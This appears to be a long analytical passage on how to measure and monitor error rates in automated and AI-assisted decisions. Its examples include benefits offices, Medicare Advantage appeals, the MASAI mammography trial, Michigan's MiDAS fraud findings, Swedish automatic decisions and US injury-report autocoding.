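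The provider may not announce a change. *Test Before You Deploy*, a 2026 study of model updates, reports that one model wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day, but the model's output failed a test the next day. The study gives a silent change to the provider's systems as the suspected cause, though one failure in a small manual test is weak evidence.

Changing either model's prompt can change the answers, the scores or both, even if the change is a well-meant addition such as "be cautious with self-employed claimants".

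A change in the mix of cases can raise the error rate even if the rule stays the same. Suppose the rule is wrong on 1% of simple releases and 6% of complicated ones. If 80% of releases are simple, the overall error rate is 2%. If a new benefit brings in more complicated claims and the split becomes 50/50, the error rate rises to 3.5%, which exceeds a tolerance of 3%.

Tests on unfamiliar material suggest that this is a serious risk. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) got better results with thresholds approved by the fixed-order test, though without a guarantee on the new data. The error rate exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data when the confidence score was trained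 to predict errors, and in 5 to 15 when the score was the model's own top probability.

Approval of a threshold of 0.95 doesn't extend to 0.93. It doesn't automatically extend to 0.97 either, because the software can release worse answers under a stricter threshold when it retries. The office can switch only to a threshold that passed the original test.

Before switching to a new version, the office can run it alongside the old one. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing such systems, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and a fresh set, and measuring the share of cases that the two versions route differently. If 30 of 1,000 fixed cases change route, experts can review those 30 first. This check misses an award that changes from 400 to 450 while the claim still goes out automatically, so the office has to compare the outputs too.

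Saeed and colleagues add a test of whether an update is worth having. They look only at cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version fixes 15 cases and breaks 7, the chance of a split at least that favourable from two equally good versions is about 7%. They accept an update if this chance is below 10% and accuracy on older kinds of case falls by no more than five points. An update that passes is probably better than the old version, but the office still needs a fresh approval to show that its released-error rate is below α.

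### Monitoring between approvals

Some changes come without warning, so an office needs to keep auditing after approval. Suppose the invented benefits office has approved a rule with an error rate of about 2% and a tolerance of 5%. A workable routine is:

1. Each month, draw 200 released claims at random and get an expert verdict on each.
2. Plot the number of errors on a control chart, a graph with a limit that ordinary variation should rarely reach.
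3. Keep a running total that picks up smaller, lasting increases.
4. Each week, compare the mix of claims and decisions with the mix at approval, and rerun a fixed set of old claims.
5. Record the automation rate and the error rate in separate columns of one log, with the model version, prompts and threshold in use.

At an error rate of 2%, the office expects 4 errors in 200. The usual control limit is three standard deviations above that, so the alarm sounds at 10 errors. If the rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs in about 0.7% of months, or once in 11 years. But the alarm has only a 55% chance of sounding in a given month if the rate jumps to 5%, and a 28% chance if it rises to 4%.

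The running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM, is used to detect those slower increases. Each month the office adds the number of errors to the total and subtracts 6, which is somewhat above the expected 4. If the result is negative, the office sets the total to zero. In this example, the alarm sounds when the total passes 6.

| Month | Automation rate | Errors in 200 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
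| January | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| February | 80% | 3 | 0 |
| March | 82% | 8 | 2 |
| April | 83% | 9 | 5 |
| May | 84% | 8 | 7 (alarm) |

No month reaches 10 errors, but the running total triggers the alarm in May. The sample contains 25 errors in 600 claims since March, or about 4%, which suggests that roughly 1,000 claims with errors have already gone out. Anyone following only the automation rate would think the system was improving.

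An office should set the alarm level by simulating many months in which nothing changes, as Saeed and colleagues did for their detectors. Repeating an ordinary significance test each month causes too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Sequential tests keep this total chance below a set limit however often the office checks. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes one that compares a lower bound on the running error rate with the rate at approval. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs such a test on every candidate threshold at once and marks those that exceed the error limit.

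The weekly checks need no expert verdicts, so they can give an earlier warning. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of a model's recent decisions with the usual mix, 50 decisions at a time. This caught 95–99% of the shifts in how often each answer was correct, which their detectors based on confidence and input text had missed. For the fixed set, Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and that the smallest change would have needed about 100. But the weekly checks can't replace the monthly audit, because they detect change rather than error. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) notes that such detectors can also fail silently or raise too many alarms, depending on the kind of change.

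The office should decide in advance how to respond to each alarm. A single serious error, such as wrongly stopping a payment to someone facing eviction, could be enough to halt automatic release for that type of claim. After a control-chart or running-total alarm, the office could switch to its stricter approved threshold, or to full human review if it doesn't have one. If a model update caused the problem, returning to the old version may be enough. The office also has to trace and recheck the claims released since the error rate began to rise. It can restore the old automation rate only after a new approval based on fresh cases.

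All of this takes staff. If the stricter threshold cuts the automation rate from 80% to 50%, caseworkers have to handle 5,000 claims a month instead of 2,000. If the office has already let its extra caseworkers go, its backlog will grow by 3,000 claims a month, and its managers will have a strong reason to dismiss the alarm.

### When the automation rate becomes the target

Managers have a similar reason if their bonuses or budgets depend on the automation rate. They can raise the rate in an afternoon by loosening the threshold, and the resulting errors may go unnoticed for months.

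In the earlier cost example, releasing 1,000 weaker cases cost the office 30,000 more than reviewing them would have, yet a manager judged only on the automation rate would earn a bonus for releasing them.

Reviewers can also come under this kind of pressure. NaviHealth, a US company now owned by UnitedHealth Group, helped insurers control spending on older and disabled people, and used an algorithm to predict how much care seriously ill patients would need. The health news site STAT (2023) reported that employees complained in 2021 that their superiors were overruling their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer rehabilitation stays. Several of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections.

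In one case that Ross and Herman investigated for STAT, the algorithm predicted that a patient would stay 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that prediction to argue that the patient no longer qualified for coverage. Two days later, the patient received notice that her insurer would stop paying.

People were still involved in the decisions, but these accounts show how management can weaken human review. If staff learn that their overrides won't stand, they will probably make fewer of them. The override rate then falls, and the algorithm appears more accurate. The accounts include no claim that NaviHealth rewarded anyone for an automation rate.

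An office can reduce this pressure by choosing rules as Cho and Sun do, first testing which ones meet the error tolerance and then picking the one with the highest automation rate from those that pass. A manager who wants a higher rate then has to improve the software or pay experts for more judgements. The auditors should report to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the automation rate, because otherwise the easiest way to raise the rate is to change what counts as an error.

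## Using appeals, outcomes and human baselines

Expert audits take staff time, but appeals, complaints and reopened cases reach an office anyway. These records can reveal mistakes that a random sample would miss. An office can't calculate an error rate from them, though, because the people who contest decisions are not a random sample of those who received them.

### What an appeal can reveal

If 30 tenants of one landlord win appeals because the software misread their lease, the office learns what to fix and which other claims to recheck. The office should group appeals by the date of the original decision, since a burst of successful appeals in June may involve decisions made with a model version installed in March.

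Complaints and reopened cases need more interpretation. A customer may complain about a correct decision that came late, and a claimant may reopen a case because their rent has gone up. Someone has to read each one to find out whether the original decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

Appeals show almost nothing about the released-error rate where software only approves requests and staff make every refusal, because people rarely contest a decision that wrongly favours them.

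A low appeal rate doesn't show that refusals are accurate. Suppose two offices each refuse 1,000 claims. The first wrongly refuses 50 people, but its letters explain clearly how to appeal, so 30 of those people appeal, along with 19 it refused correctly. The second wrongly refuses 200 people, and its letters are so unclear that only 20 of those people appeal, along with 8 it refused correctly. The second office has a lower appeal rate, 2.8% compared with 4.9%, even though it makes four times as many wrong refusals.

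Many US patients don't know that they can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer who did appeal, was denied a liver transplant several times before her insurer approved it. Anyone who counts upheld denials as correct decisions would have counted hers as correct until the last appeal. Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters, helped her. If such tools become common, appeal rates could rise without any change in the quality of decisions.

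### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The most detailed public figures on appeals against insurers come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many people on Medicare choose. Nearly all members need prior authorisation for some kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, gives the totals for all insurers. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from its percentages.

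| | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

These figures cover all denials, not only those involving AI, so they are not evidence of how accurate AI is. A bill before Congress would require plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using AI or similar technology.

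Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they think they have a strong case, so the 88.5% of denials that were not appealed may include a much smaller share of mistakes than the 80.7% overturned on appeal. Applying the 80.7% to every denial would give 3.3 million wrong denials, which may therefore be much too high. The overturned denials make up only 9.3% of all denials. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

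Other evidence points towards the lower part of that range. The health department's inspector general found that 13% of Medicare Advantage denials were for care that met original Medicare's coverage criteria, according to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026). At that rate, about 530,000 of the 2024 denials would have met the criteria, but this isn't an estimate for 2024 because the finding led to a 2023 rule against using stricter coverage criteria than original Medicare's. The finding still shows how far an overturn rate can be from the error rate.

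An overturned denial isn't always a mistake by the insurer. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. An office that wants to learn from its appeals should record whether the decision was wrong on the original file or was overturned because of new evidence.

The figures also vary between insurers. Members and their doctors appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health but only 1.6% at Kaiser, where 51% of appeals succeeded. The other 98.4% of Kaiser's denials never went to appeal, so the low appeal rate doesn't show that they were right.

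The appeal process can affect the overturn rate. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the inspector general suggested this may encourage plans to examine first appeals more closely. In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, where outside review is not automatic.

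The latest Medicare Advantage overturn rate is 67%, but comparing it with the earlier 80.7% doesn't show a trend because the 67% covers only standard, non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, weighted by enrolment. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025, so the latest share of denials appealed is still 2024's 11.5%. An insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

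An office can fill this gap by having experts judge a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal, and 80 of those refusals are overturned as wrong. Experts then judge 200 of the other 900 and find 10 wrong, or 5%, which suggests about 45 wrong refusals among the 900. The estimated error rate for all refusals is 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%, compared with an overturn rate of 80% on appeal.

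### Comparing AI and staff on the same cases

An AI system's error rate is more informative alongside that of the people who would otherwise do the work, but the comparison is imperfect because staff usually handle the harder cases.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases, of which 80% are easy. Before automation, staff make errors on 1% of the easy cases and 8% of the hard ones. The AI then takes over all the easy cases and gets 1.5% of them wrong.

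| | Cases | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 80 (staff, 1%) | 120 (AI, 1.5%) |
| Hard | 2,000 | 160 (staff, 8%) | 160 (staff, 8%) |
| All | 10,000 | 240 (2.4%) | 280 (2.8%) |

The overall error rate has risen from 2.4% to 2.8%. The AI makes 50% more errors than staff did on the easy cases, while staff are as accurate as before on each kind of case. However, a report that compared the AI's 1.5% error rate with the staff's 8% would make the AI look more than five times as accurate, and the staff's error rate would appear to have risen from 2.4% to 8%.

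Using the old staff average as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, since 1.5% also looks better than 2.4%. The office has to score AI and staff on the same cases, or at least on cases of the same kind. (The mix of cases distorts automation rates in a similar way.)

Automation could still be worthwhile if it gives staff more time for the hard cases. Staff would have to reduce their error rate on those cases from 8% to 6% to bring the overall error rate back to 2.4%. The office can check whether this happens, but shouldn't assume that it will.

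### Running the AI silently beside staff

The easiest fair comparison is to run the AI on live cases while staff continue to decide them. The system records the AI's answers but doesn't show them to staff or act on them. The AI should work from each file as it was when it arrived, because a caseworker may later obtain a missing payslip that makes the case easier.

This design needs relatively few expert verdicts because only the cases where the AI and the caseworker disagree affect the difference between their error counts. When they give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the case adds equally to both counts.

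Suppose the AI and the caseworkers disagree on 100 of 2,000 cases. Experts who don't know which answer came from whom find the AI right in 60, the caseworkers right in 35 and neither right in 5. On those cases, the caseworkers made 65 errors and the AI made 40, so the AI's error rate is lower by 25 out of 2,000, or 1.25 percentage points. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 35 would occur about 1.4% of the time. To find either error rate by itself, experts would also have to judge a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

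A close example is breast screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram in many European programmes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which added an AI reader and hid its results from both radiologists. The AI could still affect decisions, because an examination with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. AI alone found 2% fewer, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more.

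The main weakness of silent running is that it doesn't show how the AI affects staff. Once the system goes live, they may trust its answers too much or, with fewer easy cases to handle, spend longer on the hard ones.

### Assigning cases at random

An office can measure those effects by randomly assigning incoming cases to the automated workflow or ordinary human handling. It should do this at intake, before anyone knows which cases the AI would release. Cases that the AI then escalates still count in the automated group. Moving them to the human group would recreate the problem in the table above.

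Experts then judge a random sample from each group without knowing which route the cases took. The result includes errors by the AI and by the staff who work with it, as well as any change in how long cases take.

The drawback is that detecting a small difference takes many cases. The office would need about 25,000 expert verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2.4% and 2.8% at the usual 5% significance level. Few offices could afford that many, but they could detect a large difference with far fewer.

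Both designs still depend on an expert's opinion of the right answer. In some kinds of work, later events provide a better test. For example, tax records may show what a claimant really earned. But offices often see these outcomes for only some cases. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Outcomes can also differ because one route received harder cases, so comparing them is most informative when the office has assigned cases to routes at random.

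### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, combined random assignment with two years of follow-up. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and AI selected which ones a second radiologist would also read. The automation rate was therefore zero, and the trial didn't test release without human review.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 105,934 women who entered at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Software assigned half to standard reading by two radiologists and half to AI-supported reading. The analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group.

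In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or below, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end, though they could see the risk score throughout.

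The software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group, and those women received standard reading. Hernström and colleagues still counted them in the AI group, so the results include the effects of such failures.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

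Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, yet found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Dropping the second reader without adding AI would probably have reduced detection. Lång (2023), the trial's lead investigator, cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which would be about 23 more in a group this size.

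Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, so detecting more isn't necessarily better. Hernström and colleagues found the types detected somewhat reassuring. Most of the 76 extra cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer. But these results didn't show how many cancers the radiologists had missed.

The follow-up addressed this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and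 93.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The top of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met that criterion. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", describes the counts correctly, but a 12% difference could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers.

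The evidence is stronger that AI-supported reading detects a larger share of cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5% (338/420) in the AI group and 73.8% (262/355) in the standard group, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although two random groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number. The trial hasn't established why. Chance may explain some of the difference of 65. The rest would be cancers that AI-supported reading found but that would otherwise have been diagnosed later or never. If many of these would never have caused harm, the rise in sensitivity overstates the benefit. Results from later screening rounds could help to distinguish between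 these explanations.

### Why agreement with people isn't enough

A cheaper study could have measured how often the AI agreed with the two radiologists. This would treat their joint decision as the truth, so every cancer they missed would count as a correct all-clear. In MASAI's standard group, 93 of the 355 known cancers, or 26%, appeared after two radiologists had cleared the women. An AI that missed all 93 would score higher than an otherwise identical one that spotted some of them, because each one spotted would count as a false alarm. The follow-up avoided this problem because the later diagnoses didn't depend on the original conclusions of the radiologists or the AI.

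The same applies to a benefits office that tests software against past decisions. If staff wrongly refused 5% of the claims, software that matched every decision would repeat those refusals.

MASAI's results apply to the arrangement it tested. All four sites used one type of mammography machine and one AI program, and the Swedish programme recalls relatively few women. The radiologists were mostly experienced, and they often overruled the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the women it placed in the highest risk category. The trial did not test releasing cases with no reader at all, as an office might do.

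A larger trial is now recruiting in the UK. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two when AI assists.

### Counting errors and delay together

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people make mistakes too, and that waiting for a person can do harm. HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026) describes Margaret Hvatum, who has a weakened immune system and depends on a weekly medicine. After she switched Medicare Advantage plans, her new insurer denied payment for it. She missed several doses, developed an infection and spent a night in hospital, at a charge of more than $18,000. This is a single case, and she missed the doses because of a denial rather than a slow queue, but a slow queue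 could also leave a patient without medicine.

AI can shorten some waits. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports on a US clinic that used AI scores to offer high-risk women an immediate reading and, if necessary, same-day tests. Women who accepted waited 87% less time for a biopsy than controls did. Only 100 of the 525 women flagged accepted, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected how quickly they returned for tests.

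An office can weigh delay against errors by assigning a cost to each. In the earlier example, automation raised the number of errors in 10,000 cases from 240 to 280. Suppose staff took 20 days to decide a case, the AI takes one day, and hard cases still take 20. Automation then saves 19 days on each of 8,000 easy cases, or 152,000 days of waiting. If an error costs 500, the 40 extra errors cost 20,000. Leaving aside savings in staff time, automation is worthwhile if each day a case waits costs more than 20,000/152,000, or about 0.13. If an error costs 5,000, the break-even point is about 1.32.

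The office doesn't need to know exactly how much harm a day's wait does, only whether it is above or below the break-even point. A day's wait probably does little harm in a routine renewal and a great deal to someone without money for food, so the office should do the calculation separately for each type of case. It should also add the time taken to correct errors. If each of the 40 extra errors is a wrongful refusal that takes 90 days to reverse, that adds 3,600 days, which barely changes the result here but matters a lot to those 40 people.

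Average and median waits can hide the worst delays. KFF found that large insurers' median response time was about a day in 2025, but 24% of insured adults said in a KFF poll that an insurer had delayed their care in the previous two years. An office should therefore also report the share of cases that take longer than a set limit.

The office could avoid the 20-day wait for many of the easy cases without automating all of them. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of 6,000 of the easy cases, the same as staff, and on 3% of the other 2,000, which gives the same 120 errors as before. If the office can recognise the 2,000 on arrival and leave them to staff, it still saves 114,000 days of waiting, three-quarters of the original saving, and the number of errors stays at 240.

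## Judging published automation claims

An office can weigh errors against delay because it has its own records. Someone judging a vendor's or an agency's claim from outside has only what the organisation chose to publish. A high automation rate counts as evidence of safe performance only if the claim also states the following:

| What the claim must state | What its absence leaves unknown |
|---|---|
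| Definition of the rate | How many cases took effect without a person reviewing them |
| Release rule | Whether a higher rate came from better software or a looser threshold |
| Released-error rate, with its confidence interval | How many released cases are wrong |
| Sampling method | Whether the error rate applies to all released cases or only to the ones someone chose to check |
| Who judged the cases, and how | Whether the judges missed errors or used a narrow definition of error |
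| Results by severity and by group | Whether the errors fall on high-stakes cases or on one group of people |
| Reviewer detection rate | How many errors people catch in the cases they review |
| Comparison with staff on the same cases | Whether the software does better or worse than the people it replaced |
| Date of the last audit | Whether the error rate describes the system now in use |

The released-error rate is the only item that measures safety directly. The sampling method, the judging procedure and the audit date determine whether it is credible. The other items matter more for some systems than for others. A missing comparison with staff is less serious if the error rate is well below a tolerance the organisation fixed in advance. The reviewer detection rate matters most when a person makes every decision with the software's help, as with the Home Office's asylum tools. A trial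 like MASAI does not need the detection rate, because it uses random assignment to measure the combined performance of the software and the reviewers.

Good evidence can also show that a system performs badly, as it did in Michigan.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that people had claimed benefits fraudulently and impose penalties on them. The agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from that period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). The counts in the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

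| | Decided by computer alone | Referred to an investigator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Findings reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 | about 44,100 |

In the terms used for the benefits office, the automation rate was 64%, the released-error rate 85% and the human-stream error rate 44%. The agency reviewed all of these findings instead of a sample, so the percentages have no sampling error.

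The figures depend on what counts as an error. According to the agency, reviewers checked whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had tried to commit fraud. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to deceive anyone. MiDAS therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud. A false finding of fraud is far more serious than a false finding of overpayment, because it brings a penalty and an accusation. The agency didn't publish how many of the 44,000 findings involved no overpayment, or how its reviewers reached their verdicts.

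Some mistakes came from the way the agency used wage records. Employers report wages by quarter, and the agency averaged them over all the weeks in the quarter. If someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job, the average was $600 a week, so they appeared to be working during the seven weeks when they claimed benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 fraud findings in which staff had some involvement. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and it had averaged the wages in 72% of those reversals. Staff involvement had not stopped the bad data from producing fraud findings.

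The lower reversal rate for referred cases doesn't prove that investigators corrected many of the computer's mistakes, since the agency may have referred stronger cases to them. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) quotes a lawyer for the claimants who blamed "the use of algorithms instead of people". That criticism is fair for the 34,200 reversals in the first column, but investigators had handled the other 9,900.

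Appeals did little to reveal the scale of the problem. They resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, and 70% of the unappealed findings turned out to be wrong. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases before them. That figure covers decisions of all kinds, so it isn't directly comparable, but it would have been far too low as an estimate of the error rate among unappealed fraud findings. In Medicare Advantage, the overturn rate is probably too high as an estimate of the error rate among unappealed decisions.

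The first results were also unrepresentative. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them. The Associated Press (2017) gave 93% as the error rate for cases that the computer had decided alone. Applying that rate to all 40,195 cases would have predicted about 37,400 reversals, about 3,200 more than the final count. If the first batch was part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

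It is also unclear where the agency drew the line between computer and human decisions. Partway through the review, it said that about 28,000 cases had "some level of staff involvement", but in the final results it counted only 22,589 in the investigator group. It may have counted some cases with only minor staff involvement in the computer group.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (WKAR, 2017) reported refunds of $20.8 million. Claimants sued in 2015, but the state did not announce a $20 million settlement to compensate them until October 2022 (Michigan Attorney General, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). A court gave final approval on 29 January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment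 Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), so it is a poor guide to how many findings were wrong.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that MiDAS was unsafe for deciding fraud. It doesn't cover the claims that MiDAS never flagged, so it can't show how much real fraud the system missed.

### Sweden's automatic decisions

The Swedish National Audit Office's 2020 audit was more favourable. The office counted automatic decisions across government and examined three kinds in detail: parental benefit, individuals' annual income tax and learner's permits for drivers. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more effective and efficient. In most cases automation had also improved legal certainty, which roughly means that decisions follow the law and treat similar cases alike. The office added that errors could have major consequences for individuals.

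These findings are evidence that automation can improve routine public decisions, and they come from an auditor with no product to sell. But they don't include a released-error rate, and the agencies' own checks were too weak to establish one. With 121 million automatic decisions in a year, an error rate of 0.01% would mean about 12,000 wrong decisions, and 1% would mean 1.2 million. An auditor's praise for the efficiency of the process could be accurate at either rate.

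Narrowing the range would not take a huge effort. By the rule of three, finding no errors in about 3,000 randomly chosen decisions of one kind would rule out an error rate of 0.1%. Covering all three kinds would take about 9,000 expert verdicts. Learner's permits and income tax use different rules and data, so a good result for one would be weak evidence about the other. The auditors counted decisions from 2019, so a new audit would have to sample current ones.

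### Coding injury reports in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did compare its coding with expert verdicts. Every year it collects hundreds of thousands of short descriptions of workplace injuries and turns them into statistics. If a sanitation worker slips while mopping a gym and breaks an arm, the bureau assigns codes for a janitor, a fracture, an arm, a slip and a floor. Staff used to choose every code by hand. Measure (2014), in *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, estimated that the initial coding took about 25,000 hours a year, or roughly five minutes for each of 300,000 cases.

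Alexander Measure, an economist at the bureau, first scored trained coders and software by how often they matched the codes already on file. Those codes came from the bureau's normal process, so they could be wrong too. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) used a much better standard. The bureau drew 1,000 random cases from 2011, hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions. The experts coded the cases without discussing them, and specialists in the national office settled disagreements.

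This effort was necessary because two experts coding the same case chose the same code only 70.4% of the time on average. The specialists also excluded two cases from the occupation test because no one could code them reliably.

Measure then compared the final verdicts with the original codes and with those of a neural network, which had not trained on these cases.

| Type of code | Correct, normal human process | Correct, neural network |
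|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source of injury | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the human process, even though that process included automated consistency checks and reviews by state and national staff. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance for any of the six types. The original codes were wrong for nearly a third of occupations and almost half of events, so Measure's earlier test had used a badly flawed standard.

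The network did better than people but still got about one occupation in five and three events in ten wrong. Many of the wrong event codes were in the right broad category. When only the first two digits, which give that category, had to be right, accuracy on events rose from 69.8% to 86.7%. A researcher counting falls in general can tolerate mistakes that would mislead someone studying one kind of fall. The codes aren't used to decide anyone's benefits, so an error rate that is acceptable here could be far too high for a benefits office.

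Rare codes were harder to assign correctly. Measure also calculated an average score that gives every code equal weight, regardless of how often it occurs. On occupations, the network scored 56.0 out of 100 and the human process 46.4, both well below their accuracy across all cases. The data are therefore less reliable for unusual jobs than the table suggests.

The bureau used the same kind of expert verdicts to set its release rule. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure describes trying every threshold from 0 to 100%. At each one, the bureau used the software's code if its confidence was above the threshold and the human code otherwise, then scored the combined results. It looked for the threshold with the best overall quality, which in the earlier notation means minimising r·e + (1 − r)·h rather than maximising r within an error limit.

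The share of codes assigned automatically grew as the software improved, but not every year. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, and the last column is a simple average of the six code types.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Average of all six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 4% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 85% |
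| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% |

The automation rate fell in 2020 because staff deliberately coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" themselves, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The software had not been trained on such cases. Once it had been, the rate rose again. In 2023 the bureau moved to a new classification of injuries and had to convert its training data, which probably explains that year's fall. Both falls are a good sign, because they suggest that the bureau automated less when it had less reason to trust the software.

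These figures are measured per code, and each case has six codes. In 2022, people assigned the six codes in 17%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 6% and 7% of cases respectively, which adds up to 48%. If no case needed a person for more than one code, only 52% of cases were fully automatic. If the manual codes overlapped as much as possible, 83% were.

The 2017 test also measured accuracy on all 1,000 cases, while the released-error rate concerns only codes above the threshold. The network got 214 of the test codes wrong. The bureau began using this kind of network for the 2018 survey, when it automated 86% of occupation codes. At that rate, a threshold would have held back 140 of the test codes. If all 140 were wrong, 74 errors would remain among the 860 released, or about 9%. If the threshold had been no better than chance at catching errors, the rate would have stayed at 21%. The true figure was presumably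 in between.

A more serious gap is the age of the test. The bureau switched to a different type of model for 2021, so the 2017 results don't cover that model or the new injury classification. The newer model builds on a language model trained on unfiltered internet text. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) lists measuring any bias inherited from that text as future work. Measure had advised the bureau to hold back a sample of cases and keep reassessing the software. Recent results from such a sample, with the errors among released codes counted separately, would update the evidence.

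### Error indicators under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online services to report on their automated content moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. Services must also publish how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed.

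A reader still has to find out what an indicator measures. In this invented example, software removes 1,000,000 posts in six months. Users contest 40,000 of the removals, and staff restore 20,000 posts. Experts also review a random sample of 1,000 removals and find that 60 were wrong.

| Possible indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals out of complaints | 20,000 / 40,000 | 50% |
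| Reversals out of all removals | 20,000 / 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Wrong removals in a random sample | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |

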